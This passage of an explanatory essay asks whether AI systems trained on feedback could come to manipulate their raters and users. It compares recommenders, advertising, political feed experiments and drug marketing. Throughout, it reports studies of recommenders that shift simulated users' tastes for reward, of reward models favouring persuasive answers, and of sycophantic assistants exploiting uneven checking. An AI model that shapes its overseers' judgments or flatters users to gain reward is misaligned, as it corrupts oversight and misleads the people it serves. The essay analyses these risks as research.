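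Some populations failed even when the outer loop compared them after every step, so a longer comparison period can't fully explain the failures. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also plays a part. A learner that tends to repeat its moves mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, so its cooperative moves coincide with good scores that the previous move earned. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, credited the wrong move in this way without any outer loop. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

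Their remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to whichever learner arrives next. This lowers s in the inequality. Swapping brought behavior in both tests close to normal, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in some cases with ten learners and a comparison at every step. A developer could try something similar by rotating raters among several models in training.

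It did not work well in a more complicated simulation of a news site, where showing people a topic always increased their interest in it and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender predict clicks more accurately, and it also increased the changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, which suggests that weak learners are less able to exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues built the changes in readers into the simulation, so the result shows that an outer loop can increase such changes, but not that real news sites cause them.

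### Training over longer horizons

A developer can also lengthen the horizon directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to compare a recommender that maximized engagement at the next step with one that maximized it over a sequence of interactions. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and users drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users whose tastes lay in two regions of the circle chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

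Carroll and colleagues used simulation to score each recommendation by two sets of tastes besides the user's current ones: the tastes the user started with, and the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that picked at random. They also trained recommenders whose reward included all three scores.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
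|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, all three scores rewarded | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, all three scores rewarded | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. It had moved most users' tastes into one small region. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, but less. Rewarding all three scores fixed most of the problem but reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30 percent.

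A real company can't look up its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from past choices. A recommender trained against that model did almost as well on the three scores combined (15.52, compared with 16.05). The method still needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues also say that they picked a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that not every real setting will be like that. The experiment is good evidence that long-horizon training finds a reward for changing people when there is one, but field studies are needed to test whether real audiences are as easy to influence.

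Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of the two-state example. It applies when a person can be in one of two states of mind, actions have deterministic effects, and the change is permanent. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, every optimal plan changes the person once the horizon is long enough. In the two-state example, those averages are 0.9 and 0.6, and a horizon of two steps is long enough.

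A longer horizon can also remove a reward for manipulation. Clickbait gets a click today but leads users to distrust the site, and a system that maximizes only the next click ignores that later effect. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, influencing the person loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence is the best plan for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but worse than doing nothing for shorter or longer ones. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait might therefore reward a system for cultivating addiction instead.

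### Whose preferences count

Scoring recommendations by people's original tastes assumes that those tastes deserve protection. Carroll and colleagues examine that assumption in the 2024 paper with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each move. The dynamic version adds θ, the person's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how they judge events. An action can change the world and the person together, with probability

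T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the system's action and t is the time step. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another. A system that adds up rewards has to use some θ at each step, and ordinary training methods determine which one without anyone discussing it.

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, but seeing it turns Bob into a believer, and he values each later one at 100 points. If the system scores each step by Bob's opinion at the time, it breaks even after two steps, and from three steps on its best plan is to keep him a believer. If it scores every step by his initial opinion, it doesn't show him any. But if Bob was already a believer when the developer recorded his opinions, the system's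 best plan under the same rule is to keep him one, even if he later has doubts.

A system that acts on people's initial opinions can also change those people. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write, so he becomes a poet and hates it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a problem with each.

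| What the system maximizes | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's opinion at each moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| Their opinion at the end | Ignores all their earlier objections |
| Their opinion at the start | Can hold them to old views, or change them anyway |
| The opinion they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them to improve on it |
| Their opinion at each moment, with all influence ruled out | May leave inaction as the only choice |
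| Their opinion of the next step only | Limits the system and still allows instant manipulation |
| One opinion chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Only plans that every version of the person prefers to inaction | Often permits nothing |

They also describe Diana, who doesn't feel like exercising when she is tired but is glad of a push once she has energy. Her case has exactly the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so no rule based only on states, actions and rewards can treat the two differently. Yet most people would probably want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. Someone therefore has to judge which changes are legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also depends on such a judgment, because it proposes that developers manage how people's preferences develop instead of satisfying fixed ones.

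Likewise, an overseer who used to reward long proofs and now prefers short ones could have become lazier or wiser, and someone has to look at the proofs to find out which.

### What a frozen reward model changes

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the reward model as the environment in which the language model trains. If the developer freezes the reward model's parameters, the judge in the two-state example stays demanding after the language model tries to shape it. Over two steps, shaping then earns 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 while serving earns 1.2, and shaping still earns less over longer episodes.

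A language model can exploit a frozen reward model but can't persuade it. However, the raters read the answers before rating them, so the ratings used to train the reward model may favour persuasive answers. If authoritative-sounding claims persuaded the raters, the reward model will have learned to score such claims highly.

Users' opinions can still change under a frozen standard, and the standard can hinder that change. In an example from the 2024 paper, a therapy chatbot trains on a reward model of Charlie's current opinions, while Charlie approves of some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those habits, even if Charlie would have come to question them without the chatbot.

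Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give a way to calculate the size of this effect. In their model, an assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V. At each step it moves M towards V by a fraction λ, and its influence pulls V towards M by a fraction α. The user also learns from experience and moves a fraction w of the way towards E, the values that best suit current conditions. Suppose E changes steadily by v per step, and leave out the model's other influences, such as friends. The update rules then imply that the user eventually trails behind by

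E − V = (v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, the gap would be v/w. If the assistant learns as fast as it pulls (λ = α), the gap doubles. If it learns a tenth as fast, the gap is eleven times v/w. If the assistant is frozen (λ = 0), the gap grows without limit. Tomašev and colleagues assume the pull and do not measure it, so these figures show only how the gap would depend on the speed of updating. Frequent updates shrink the gap, but they also let the assistant adopt whatever views it has helped to create.

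Fresh ratings create the same problem during training. Suppose forty raters supply the data for a reward model. The developer freezes the reward model, uses it to train a language model, and releases the language model. The raters use the new model at work for several months and get used to answers without sources. When they rate answers for the next version, they no longer mark answers down for missing sources, so the second reward model learns the easier standard.

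Training never rewarded the first model for changing the raters' standards, since its episodes ended long before the change. The change may have been an accident, but the next model still benefits from it. The developer could detect it by asking people who have never used the model to rate some of the same answers. Asking the original raters whether they are happy would not help. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about retraining reward models: once Bob has become a believer, he may ask for more of the same.

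### Repeated releases and longer tasks

Repeated retraining can also end up rewarding such accidents. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each model on outputs that users had selected from its predecessor. Later models could find much longer plans than the first ones. Corrêa and colleagues also show mathematically that this cycle amounts to reinforcement learning with an unwritten reward that depends on what users keep. Their experiments concern planning skill, not changes in users' standards. But if users keep the answers they enjoy, their enjoyment is part of the reward, whether or not the developer intended it.

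How far into the future such a cycle optimizes depends on what the developer measures. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. Although such a system picks one video at a time, Carroll and colleagues prove that if a company keeps retraining the predictor on the results of its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up making the same choices as reinforcement learning over the whole session. Its horizon is the longest period its metrics cover. A chatbot company that selects training data by whether users renewed their subscriptions a month later would have a horizon of about a month, even if every training episode was a single answer. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate long-term predictions are hard to make and that real recommenders are more complicated than their model.

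This makes the contrast between slow firms and fast training less clear. Gradient pressure within short episodes is fast, but it gives little reward for changing anyone's later standards. The slower cycle of releasing, measuring and retraining can give such a reward, and it runs closer to a company's pace. Each round can include data on very many users, though, so the system may learn more from a few rounds than a firm would from a few quarters of sales figures.

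Developers can also train agents on tasks that take many steps, where reward at the end can reinforce actions near the beginning. This longer horizon rewards shaping the overseer only if the episode also includes a judge whose later opinion affects the reward. An agent that repairs software and gets its reward from automatic tests has nobody to persuade, however long the job takes. But if an agent discusses its plan with a user, works for an hour and then receives that user's rating, anything it said early on to lower the user's expectations can earn credit.

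In 2024, Carroll and colleagues wrote that training on a user's live feedback throughout a conversation was not known to be common. They thought long-horizon training would plausibly use a standard fixed at the start, which removes the direct reward for changing the judge but can still hold users to their old opinions. So longer tasks extend the period over which an action is credited with later rewards, but whether shaping the judge increases reward depends on how much of the reward comes from people who take part in the episode. Experiments that train models on judges who can be gamed give more direct evidence.

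### Sycophancy from uneven checking

Sycophancy can arise without long horizons, changed standards or any reward for agreement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company whose assistant is less reliable on some topic than advertised. The user doesn't know this, and judges the assistant by its answers and by what she finds when she checks them. The company wants the assistant to look as reliable as advertised, because users leave once they are convinced it isn't. The company chooses in advance a rule for how the assistant turns its evidence into answers, and the user knows the rule.

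This tax bill is invented, but uses the numbers from one of their examples. A user expects to owe $1,000, give or take $100. The assistant finds evidence that points to $1,200. Because it is not very reliable on tax, it should give this evidence a weight of only 0.3, which makes its honest estimate $1,060. An assistant as reliable as advertised would give the same evidence a weight of 0.97 and answer $1,194. An answer further from what the user expected therefore makes the assistant look more reliable, so the company gains by exaggerating.

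| How often the user checks | Best answer for the company |
|---|---|
| Never | $1,108 |
| A quarter of the time | $1,071 |
| Always | $1,064 |
| Rarely if the answer is close to $1,000, up to a quarter of the time if it is surprising | Less than $1,060 |

In the first three rows, the chance of a check is the same for every answer. More checking reduces the exaggeration, but Cheng and Reshidi prove that no amount of checking removes it. In the last row, the user checks surprising answers more often. Checks hurt the company even when the assistant is honest, because a less reliable assistant tends to be further from the truth. The company therefore does best by moving its answers towards what the user already believes, since she checks those answers less. With these numbers, the assistant is sycophantic in about 85 percent of cases and exaggerates in the rest, where its evidence is furthest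 from her expectation.

The user's standards stay the same throughout, and the company exploits a weakness in what she checks. Sycophancy in an assistant is therefore not evidence that it has changed anyone's standards, or even that its training rewarded agreement. The model describes a company's deliberate choice, not a training process. But raters who look up only the claims that surprise them would give unsurprising answers a similar advantage.

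Cheng and Reshidi's account also predicts where sycophancy should appear. It should become rare on topics where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised. It should also become rare on topics where the assistant knows almost nothing, because its honest answers would all be so close to what the user expects that they would reveal how little it knows. Raising the advertised reliability while the assistant stays the same makes sycophancy more common, since each check then does more damage. Cheng and Reshidi find no way of checking that makes the assistant fully honest. A user who started checking every answer equally often would get exaggeration instead of flattery.

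## Field studies of how far firms move demand and how fast they learn

Galbraith believed that large producers could shape customers' demand to suit their own needs. This is hard to check because companies advertise most when and where they already expect to sell the most. An ice cream maker buys more advertising in July, but it would sell more then anyway. To measure the effect of advertising, researchers need differences in advertising that are unrelated to what people would have bought without it.

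### Television advertising in supermarkets

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, found such differences in how American television stations sell advertising slots. Advertisers buy up to 80 percent of slots well in advance, often through agencies that buy in bulk and divide the slots among clients. Stations sell the rest during the year, and prices and availability vary from city to city. A brand can therefore get more advertising in one city than another, or get it a week earlier than it wanted, for reasons unrelated to local demand.

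Shapiro and colleagues studied 288 established brands and more than 12,000 stores from 2010 to 2014. They related each brand's weekly sales to its local advertising, controlling for each store's usual sales, the season, national changes from month to month, prices and rivals' advertising. The results were almost the same when they looked only at counties on either side of a border between two television markets, where similar shoppers see different ads.

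They report elasticities, the percentage change in sales when advertising rises by 1 percent. Their figures include sales up to a year later and assume that an ad's effect fades by 10 percent a week. The mean elasticity was 0.023 and the median was 0.014. At the mean, 10 percent more advertising raises sales by about 0.2 percent, and doubling advertising raises them by about 1.6 percent. Two thirds of the estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Price had a much larger effect. On average, a 1 percent price cut went with a 1.6 percent rise in sales.

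Earlier research found larger effects. Between 1982 and 1988, experimenters used cable television to show different ads to randomly chosen households. The average elasticity for established products in these experiments was 0.05. Reviews of the published literature give averages above 0.15. The table applies each figure to a brand with the sample's median yearly sales ($341 million) and median television advertising ($10.5 million). It assumes that the manufacturer earns 30 cents, before advertising costs, on each dollar that shoppers spend. Increasing advertising by 10% would cost this brand $1.05 million.

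| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | Extra sales | Extra profit before paying for the ads | Gain or loss after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and colleagues, median | 0.014 | $0.48 million | $0.14 million | −$0.91 million |
| Shapiro and colleagues, mean | 0.023 | $0.78 million | $0.24 million | −$0.81 million |
| Cable experiments, 1980s | 0.05 | $1.71 million | $0.51 million | −$0.54 million |
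| Published literature | 0.15 | $5.12 million | $1.53 million | +$0.48 million |

The extra advertising is profitable only under the estimate from the published literature. Shapiro and colleagues did a similar calculation for each brand and found that more than 80 percent lost money on an average week's advertising. About a third made more money than they would have by not advertising at all, although for most brands the estimates were too imprecise to tell a gain from a loss.

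The gap between the estimates probably has several causes. Journals are more likely to publish large effects, and some studies credit advertising with sales that would have happened anyway. When Shapiro and colleagues left out their controls for store, season and month, their median estimate doubled to 0.030. That is still far below 0.15, so this kind of error can't explain the whole gap. The cable experiments used random assignment, and their organizers almost certainly didn't favour large results when reporting them, so the drop from 0.05 to 0.023 may reflect a real decline in the power of television advertising since the 1980s. But each test was small, with at most about 3,000 households.

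These results suggest that the corporate precedent is weaker than Galbraith thought, at least for well-known groceries. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that companies keep paying for advertising that loses money because managers may trust inflated estimates, or may fear for their jobs if they show that their own campaigns failed.

### Why companies learn slowly

Even a company that wants to know whether its advertising works can easily get the wrong answer. eBay paid search engines to show its ads to people who searched for various terms, including its own name, and people who clicked on these ads often bought something. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran large experiments to find out how many of those purchases the ads had caused. Ads on searches for the brand name had no measurable short-term benefit, because people who search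 for "eBay" are usually on their way to the site already. Ads on other search terms won over new and infrequent customers, but most of the money was spent on reaching frequent customers who would have bought anyway. Overall returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates.

Most companies would struggle to run an experiment large enough to learn this. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. In their example, a typical two-week campaign costs a retailer 14 cents per person, and half of each dollar of sales is gross profit. To earn a 25 percent return, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person, which yields 17.5 cents of gross profit. Average sales over the two weeks are $7 per person, but the standard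 deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

Suppose the retailer shows the ads to one group and compares it with an equally large group that doesn't see them. The expected t-statistic, which measures how clearly the difference stands out from the noise, is

t = √(N/2) × Δ/σ

N is the number of people in each group, Δ is the difference in average sales and σ is the standard deviation. With a million people in each group, t is √500,000 × 0.35/75, or 3.3, which is enough to detect the effect reliably. With 100,000 in each group, t falls to 1.04, and the retailer would miss the effect of this healthy campaign 74 percent of the time.

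Detecting that a campaign has some effect is also easier than measuring its return. The campaign breaks even if it raises sales by 28 cents per person, so the retailer has to detect a difference of 7 cents to tell a 25 percent return from breaking even. Setting t = 3 in the formula and solving for the sample size gives the total number of people needed across both groups.

| What the retailer wants to know | Difference to detect | People needed |
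|---|---|---|
| Did a campaign with a 25 percent return have any effect? | $0.35 | 1.7 million |
| Did a campaign with a 25 percent return beat breaking even? | $0.07 | 41 million |
| Did a campaign with a 10 percent return beat breaking even? | $0.028 | 258 million |

The last experiment would need to include most of the American population. Only three of the 25 real experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even.

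Changes in what people want are harder still to detect, because the benefit arrives slowly. Suppose the same 35 cents came in gradually over a year instead of two weeks. The retailer would have to detect it against a year of ordinary purchases. If spending in one fortnight is independent of spending in the next, the variance would be 26 times larger, and the experiment would need 26 times as many people, or about 43 million, just to show that the campaign had any effect.

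Without experiments, the errors are much larger. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 each time it persuades someone to buy, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the company aims the ad at people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than everyone else, the difference in buying rates between those who saw it and those who didn't will be about 600 times the effect it needs to break even. They quote the president of a large data company who recommended this comparison and used it to report a 300 percent improvement.

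As a result, the market does little to weed out bad advertising. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar companies in the same industry spent very different amounts on advertising. They expect very large companies to gain an advantage as experiments become more common, because only those companies have enough customers to get clear results.

This limits what we can infer about AI from the small elasticities. They show what companies achieved when they could barely tell which campaigns worked. An AI system with quick and accurate feedback might find more effective methods. But the effects might also be small because people who have bought the same detergent for years are hard to persuade, in which case better feedback wouldn't help much. The supermarket data can't separate these explanations.

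### What sales figures leave out

The method that makes the television estimates credible also excludes the kind of influence Galbraith had in mind. If decades of steady advertising led Americans to drink cola with meals, that effect is now part of every store's usual cola sales, which Shapiro and colleagues subtract before estimating the effect of ads. They therefore measure only the effect of small departures from a brand's normal advertising. For the median brand, the accumulated advertising that people had seen varied by only about 3 percent of its average once the controls were in place, so their estimate of what would happen with no advertising at all extrapolates a long way from the data. Their findings may also not apply to new products, where an ad can introduce a want that nobody had before.

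Another gap is the effect of advertising on demand for a whole category, such as coffee machines in the earlier example. Shapiro and colleagues estimated how advertising by a brand's top competitor affected the brand's sales. The effects centred on zero, with about a tenth significantly positive and a tenth significantly negative. In some markets, rivals clearly benefit. An earlier study by Shapiro found that advertising for one antidepressant also increased sales of others. Each of the five coffee-machine makers' own sales figures will understate how much the campaigns together have changed what people want if the advertising also helps rivals, and overstate it if the campaigns mainly take customers from one another.

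A ban on tobacco advertising would be a better test of demand for a whole category, because it stops every brand's campaigns at once and lasts long enough for a new generation to grow up without them. But governments often raise tobacco taxes and restrict smoking in public around the same time. A convincing study would have to separate the effects of these policies, for example by comparing places that introduced them in different orders.

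Advertising can also be profitable without increasing sales. It may make customers less sensitive to price, as a reply to Shapiro and colleagues in the trade publication AdExchanger points out. The profit calculations leave out this effect because they hold prices fixed. In the example above, the brand could pay for its extra $1.05 million of advertising by charging about 0.3 percent more, if it kept the whole increase and lost no sales. This effect is a closer parallel to overseer shaping than a rise in sales is, because a customer who minds high prices less has become easier to satisfy.

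### How much faster a platform can learn

Social media companies can measure their effects with far fewer people than the retailer needed. Suppose that users click on 5 percent of the posts they see, and a new ranking method raises clicks by 5 percent, the same proportion as 35 cents on $7. By the same formula, the company needs about 274,000 post views to detect this reliably. If each user sees 100 posts a day, that is one day's use by about 2,700 people, while the retailer needed 1.7 million people for two weeks. These click rates are invented, and a real test would have to be larger because one person's clicks are not independent. But the company can still get its answer in days and then automatically adjust what it shows.

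Platforms can also run much larger tests than most advertisers can. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a test in which Twitter, working with academics, randomly gave about two million users a chronological feed. The ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

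Recommendation algorithms are therefore a better precedent than supermarket advertising for a system in training. They learn from a stream of automatic scores, as a language model does from a reward model, and those scores come from the same people the algorithms affect. But the fast feedback covers only what people click on, not what they want. To learn whether a feed has changed its users, a company has to keep different groups on different feeds for weeks or longer and compare them.

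### Feeds that misread their users

Russell claimed that a feed can earn more clicks by changing its users' preferences than by serving them. Much of the evidence people cite for this concerns a different problem, in which the feed misjudges what its users prefer.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The users installed a browser extension that recorded posts from accounts they followed and posts in the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. The researchers scored the posts on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and compared them with each user's own values. Posts from followed accounts generally matched the user's values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values than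 posts that agreed with them.

Replies seem to cause the mismatch. People mostly like and repost posts they agree with, but they often reply to posts that annoy them. Replies were only 6.8 percent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet they had an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed next. Someone who argues with a post about immigration gets more posts like it. Three of the researchers write in Stuff that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

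Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found a similar pattern on Twitter. Its algorithm showed users more emotional posts hostile to the other political side than a chronological feed did, and users said these posts made them feel worse.

This is closer to exploiting a weakness than to changing people's standards. People find it hard to ignore a provocation, and the algorithm gets more engagement as a result, but they still dislike what it shows them. If the feed had already taught them to enjoy such posts, the gap between what they engage with and what they want to see would be smaller. The X study was observational and didn't track whether anyone's values changed, so it can't rule out slower effects. It does show that a feed can serve its users badly without having changed them.

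X's response also fits this reading, because the feed soon improved after engineers changed what the algorithm maximized, with no need to change users' values back. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, said publicly that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of the same. The month before the study came out, X gave predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight. Bier said this cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

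### Feeds that change their users

The best evidence that a feed can change people comes from another experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The researchers worked independently of X, and 4,965 people finished the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

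Switching it on made people more conservative on several current issues. The table gives the main effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No significant effect |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | No significant effect |
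| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No significant effect |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | No significant effect | No significant effect |

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that such effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks.

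Earlier experiments may have found no effect on political attitudes because they only switched the algorithm off, after it had already influenced whom people followed. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't change. On X, people who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their feeds if they had switched it off again. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that, at the end of the experiment, these users' chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed off the algorithm.

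Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from those who had kept the default, perhaps by being more responsive to new content. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, but couldn't rule out unmeasured ones. The result for switching the algorithm on is also based on only about 1,200 people, and seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents. What X's algorithm promotes depends partly on what its owner wants, so another platform might push opinions in a different direction or not at all.

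Russell's claim also requires that the change in opinion make users easier to predict or engage, and that the algorithm learned to cause the change for that reason. Gauthier and colleagues found that both engagement and conservative views increased, but the algorithm also showed people posts that were much more popular, which would have raised engagement even if nobody's views had changed. To test whether the change in users matters for engagement or prediction, researchers could put everyone on the same feed after the seven weeks. If the people who had been on the algorithmic feed still clicked more, or their clicks were easier to predict, the change in them would benefit X.

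The third step would require evidence about how the company trained the algorithm. A system that picks whatever people are likely to click today may shift their opinions as a side effect, even if the shift reduces later clicks. The long-horizon recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation changed its users because that increased its reward. No field study here shows a real recommender doing the same.

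These experiments give even less support to Russell's suggestion that feeds make people more extreme. Switching on X's algorithm left partisanship and hostility to the other party unchanged, and Twitter found no special boost for extreme groups in its own test. Seven weeks may be too short to detect such changes. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues. We can reasonably conclude that at least one feed has changed what its users think, but it is too early to say that feeds do this because it makes users easier to satisfy.

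The size of the effect on X also suggests how hard it would be to notice a similar change in a small group of overseers. By the formula from the advertising example, reliably detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations takes about 1,250 people in each group, which is easy for a platform with millions of users. A developer with forty raters could compare twenty who use its model every day with twenty who never have, but it would reliably detect only a shift of about 0.95 standard deviations or more in their average standards, about eight times the shift on X. The developer would do better to have the same raters score a fixed set of answers before they start using the model and again some months later, so that it could compare each rater's second scores with their first.

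## Markets where a few people judge for many

Shoppers who buy a bad detergent use it themselves, but when a doctor prescribes a poor drug, the patient takes it, and when a credit rating agency overrates a bond, investors lose money if the borrower fails to repay. AI overseers are usually more like the doctor and the agency, because there are few of them and other people bear most of the harm from their mistakes. The small effects of supermarket advertising may therefore be a poor guide to how easily a seller can sway doctors or rating agencies, or an AI system can sway its overseers.

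### Why one official may err more than a million consumers

In *Paternalism and Psychology*, Glaeser (2006) argued that people make more errors when someone profits from misleading them, when misleading them is easy, and when they have little reason to find out the truth. He was replying to economists who thought that consumers' mistakes strengthened the case for letting governments choose for them. Glaeser expected government officials to make more mistakes than consumers do.

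His models concern an activity such as smoking, whose benefit, B, is smaller than its true cost, C + ε. A consumer knows the true cost with probability P, and an official who decides for everyone knows it with probability π. Anyone who doesn't know it thinks the cost is only C, which is less than B, and so chooses wrongly.

In the first model, the consumer and the official can both put effort into learning the truth. The consumer stops when the likely benefit to her no longer justifies a little more effort. The official makes the same calculation but gives her welfare only a fraction β of the weight she gives it, so he stops sooner and knows less. Glaeser admits that an official might have better ways of learning, or that his effort might benefit many people at once.

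There is some evidence that incentives reduce errors. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Glaeser cites a later version in which higher stakes halved this conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard, perhaps because people looked to the group for clues. Paying raters for accuracy could similarly make them defer more to a confident-sounding answer from the model when they can't judge a difficult answer themselves.

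The second model is about the cost of persuasion. A firm earns J from each of N people who take up the activity, and it can pay to make errors more likely. Misleading the consumers costs g(N) × h(1 − P), and misleading one official costs g(1) × h(1 − π). Glaeser assumes that g rises with the number of people to persuade, and that each further increase in the chance of error costs more than the last. The firm keeps spending until more persuasion would no longer pay for itself, which happens when

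N × J = g(N) × h′(1 − P) for the consumers

N × J = g(1) × h′(1 − π) for the official

h′ is the rate at which h rises as error becomes more likely. The left sides are equal because the official decides for all N people. Since g(1) is smaller than g(N), h′ must be larger for the official, so the official errs more often and P is greater than π.

In Glaeser's model, the official is as easy to persuade as any single consumer, which seems to underestimate officials. The table uses invented numbers that make the official much harder to persuade. The firm earns $1 per person, h(x) is x²/2, and g is $10 for each consumer but $2 million for the official.

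| People affected | Chance of error if they choose for themselves | Chance of error if the official chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 200,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 50% |
| 2,000,000 | 10% | 100% |

This official is 200,000 times harder to persuade than a consumer, but he makes more errors once he decides for more than 200,000 people. As in the earlier example with forty overseers, the important factor is how much depends on each judge.

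Like the earlier inequality, this result assumes that persuading more people costs more, which may not be true of a television campaign. Glaeser adds that persuasion also costs a firm more when courts, legislators and the executive all have to agree, because the firm must then persuade several people. The model also has only one firm persuading. A rival with the opposite interest might correct the official's mistakes, as the rival drug companies did for the doctor in the game with two AI providers.

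Glaeser argues that officials are cheaper to persuade than consumers, citing how much less companies spend on persuading them. Lobbyists in the United States spent $1.56 billion in 2000, while Pfizer alone spent $2.96 billion on advertising in a single year. He concedes that total spending is not the same as the cost of changing one more mind. The comparison is even weaker than he concedes, because his own model can predict that a firm will spend more on an official than on consumers. In the row with a million people, the firm's best plan is to spend $50,000 on the consumers or $250,000 on the official, since money spent on the official does more. Low spending on lobbying could therefore mean either that a little is enough or that lobbying often fails.

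### Drug marketing to doctors

Drug companies spend most of their marketing money on doctors, who judge drugs for many patients. *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) puts the amount directed at American doctors in 2012 at $23 billion. Much of it pays for detailing, in which a sales representative visits a doctor, often bringing lunch, and describes a drug's benefits.

Between 2006 and 2012, some American teaching hospitals restricted these visits. Ian Larkin and colleagues (2017) used the change to estimate how the visits affected prescribing. They compared 2,126 doctors at 19 of these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors not covered by such a policy, using 16 million prescriptions for eight kinds of drug. After the restrictions, the average market share of a promoted drug fell by 1.67 percentage points from 19.3 percent, a drop of about 9 percent. The average share of an unpromoted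 drug rose by 0.84 points from 14.2 percent. The study's abstract appears in katheride's library post *Marketing Restrictions Change Prescribing Patterns*.

The details of the policies seem to have mattered. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that limited gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and set up a way to enforce the rules. It changed significantly at only one of the eight hospitals that left out at least one of these measures. The hospitals chose their own policies, so those with stricter policies may also have had doctors who were more willing to change.

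Prescribing fewer promoted drugs isn't necessarily good for patients, because sales representatives also tell doctors about new treatments. In an editorial quoted by Psychiatric News (2017), Colette DeJong and R. Adams Dudley warned that restricting their visits without replacing this education has its own risks.

Carey and colleagues tested whether the education helps. They linked Medicare records for 99 cancer drugs to a federal database of drug companies' payments to doctors from 2014 to 2018. Of these payments, 97 percent were meals and 90 percent were worth less than $35. Companies target doctors who already prescribe a lot, so Carey and colleagues compared each doctor's prescribing just before and after a payment. Spending on the promoted drug rose by 4 percent over the following year. The increase began in the month of the payment and faded within a year.

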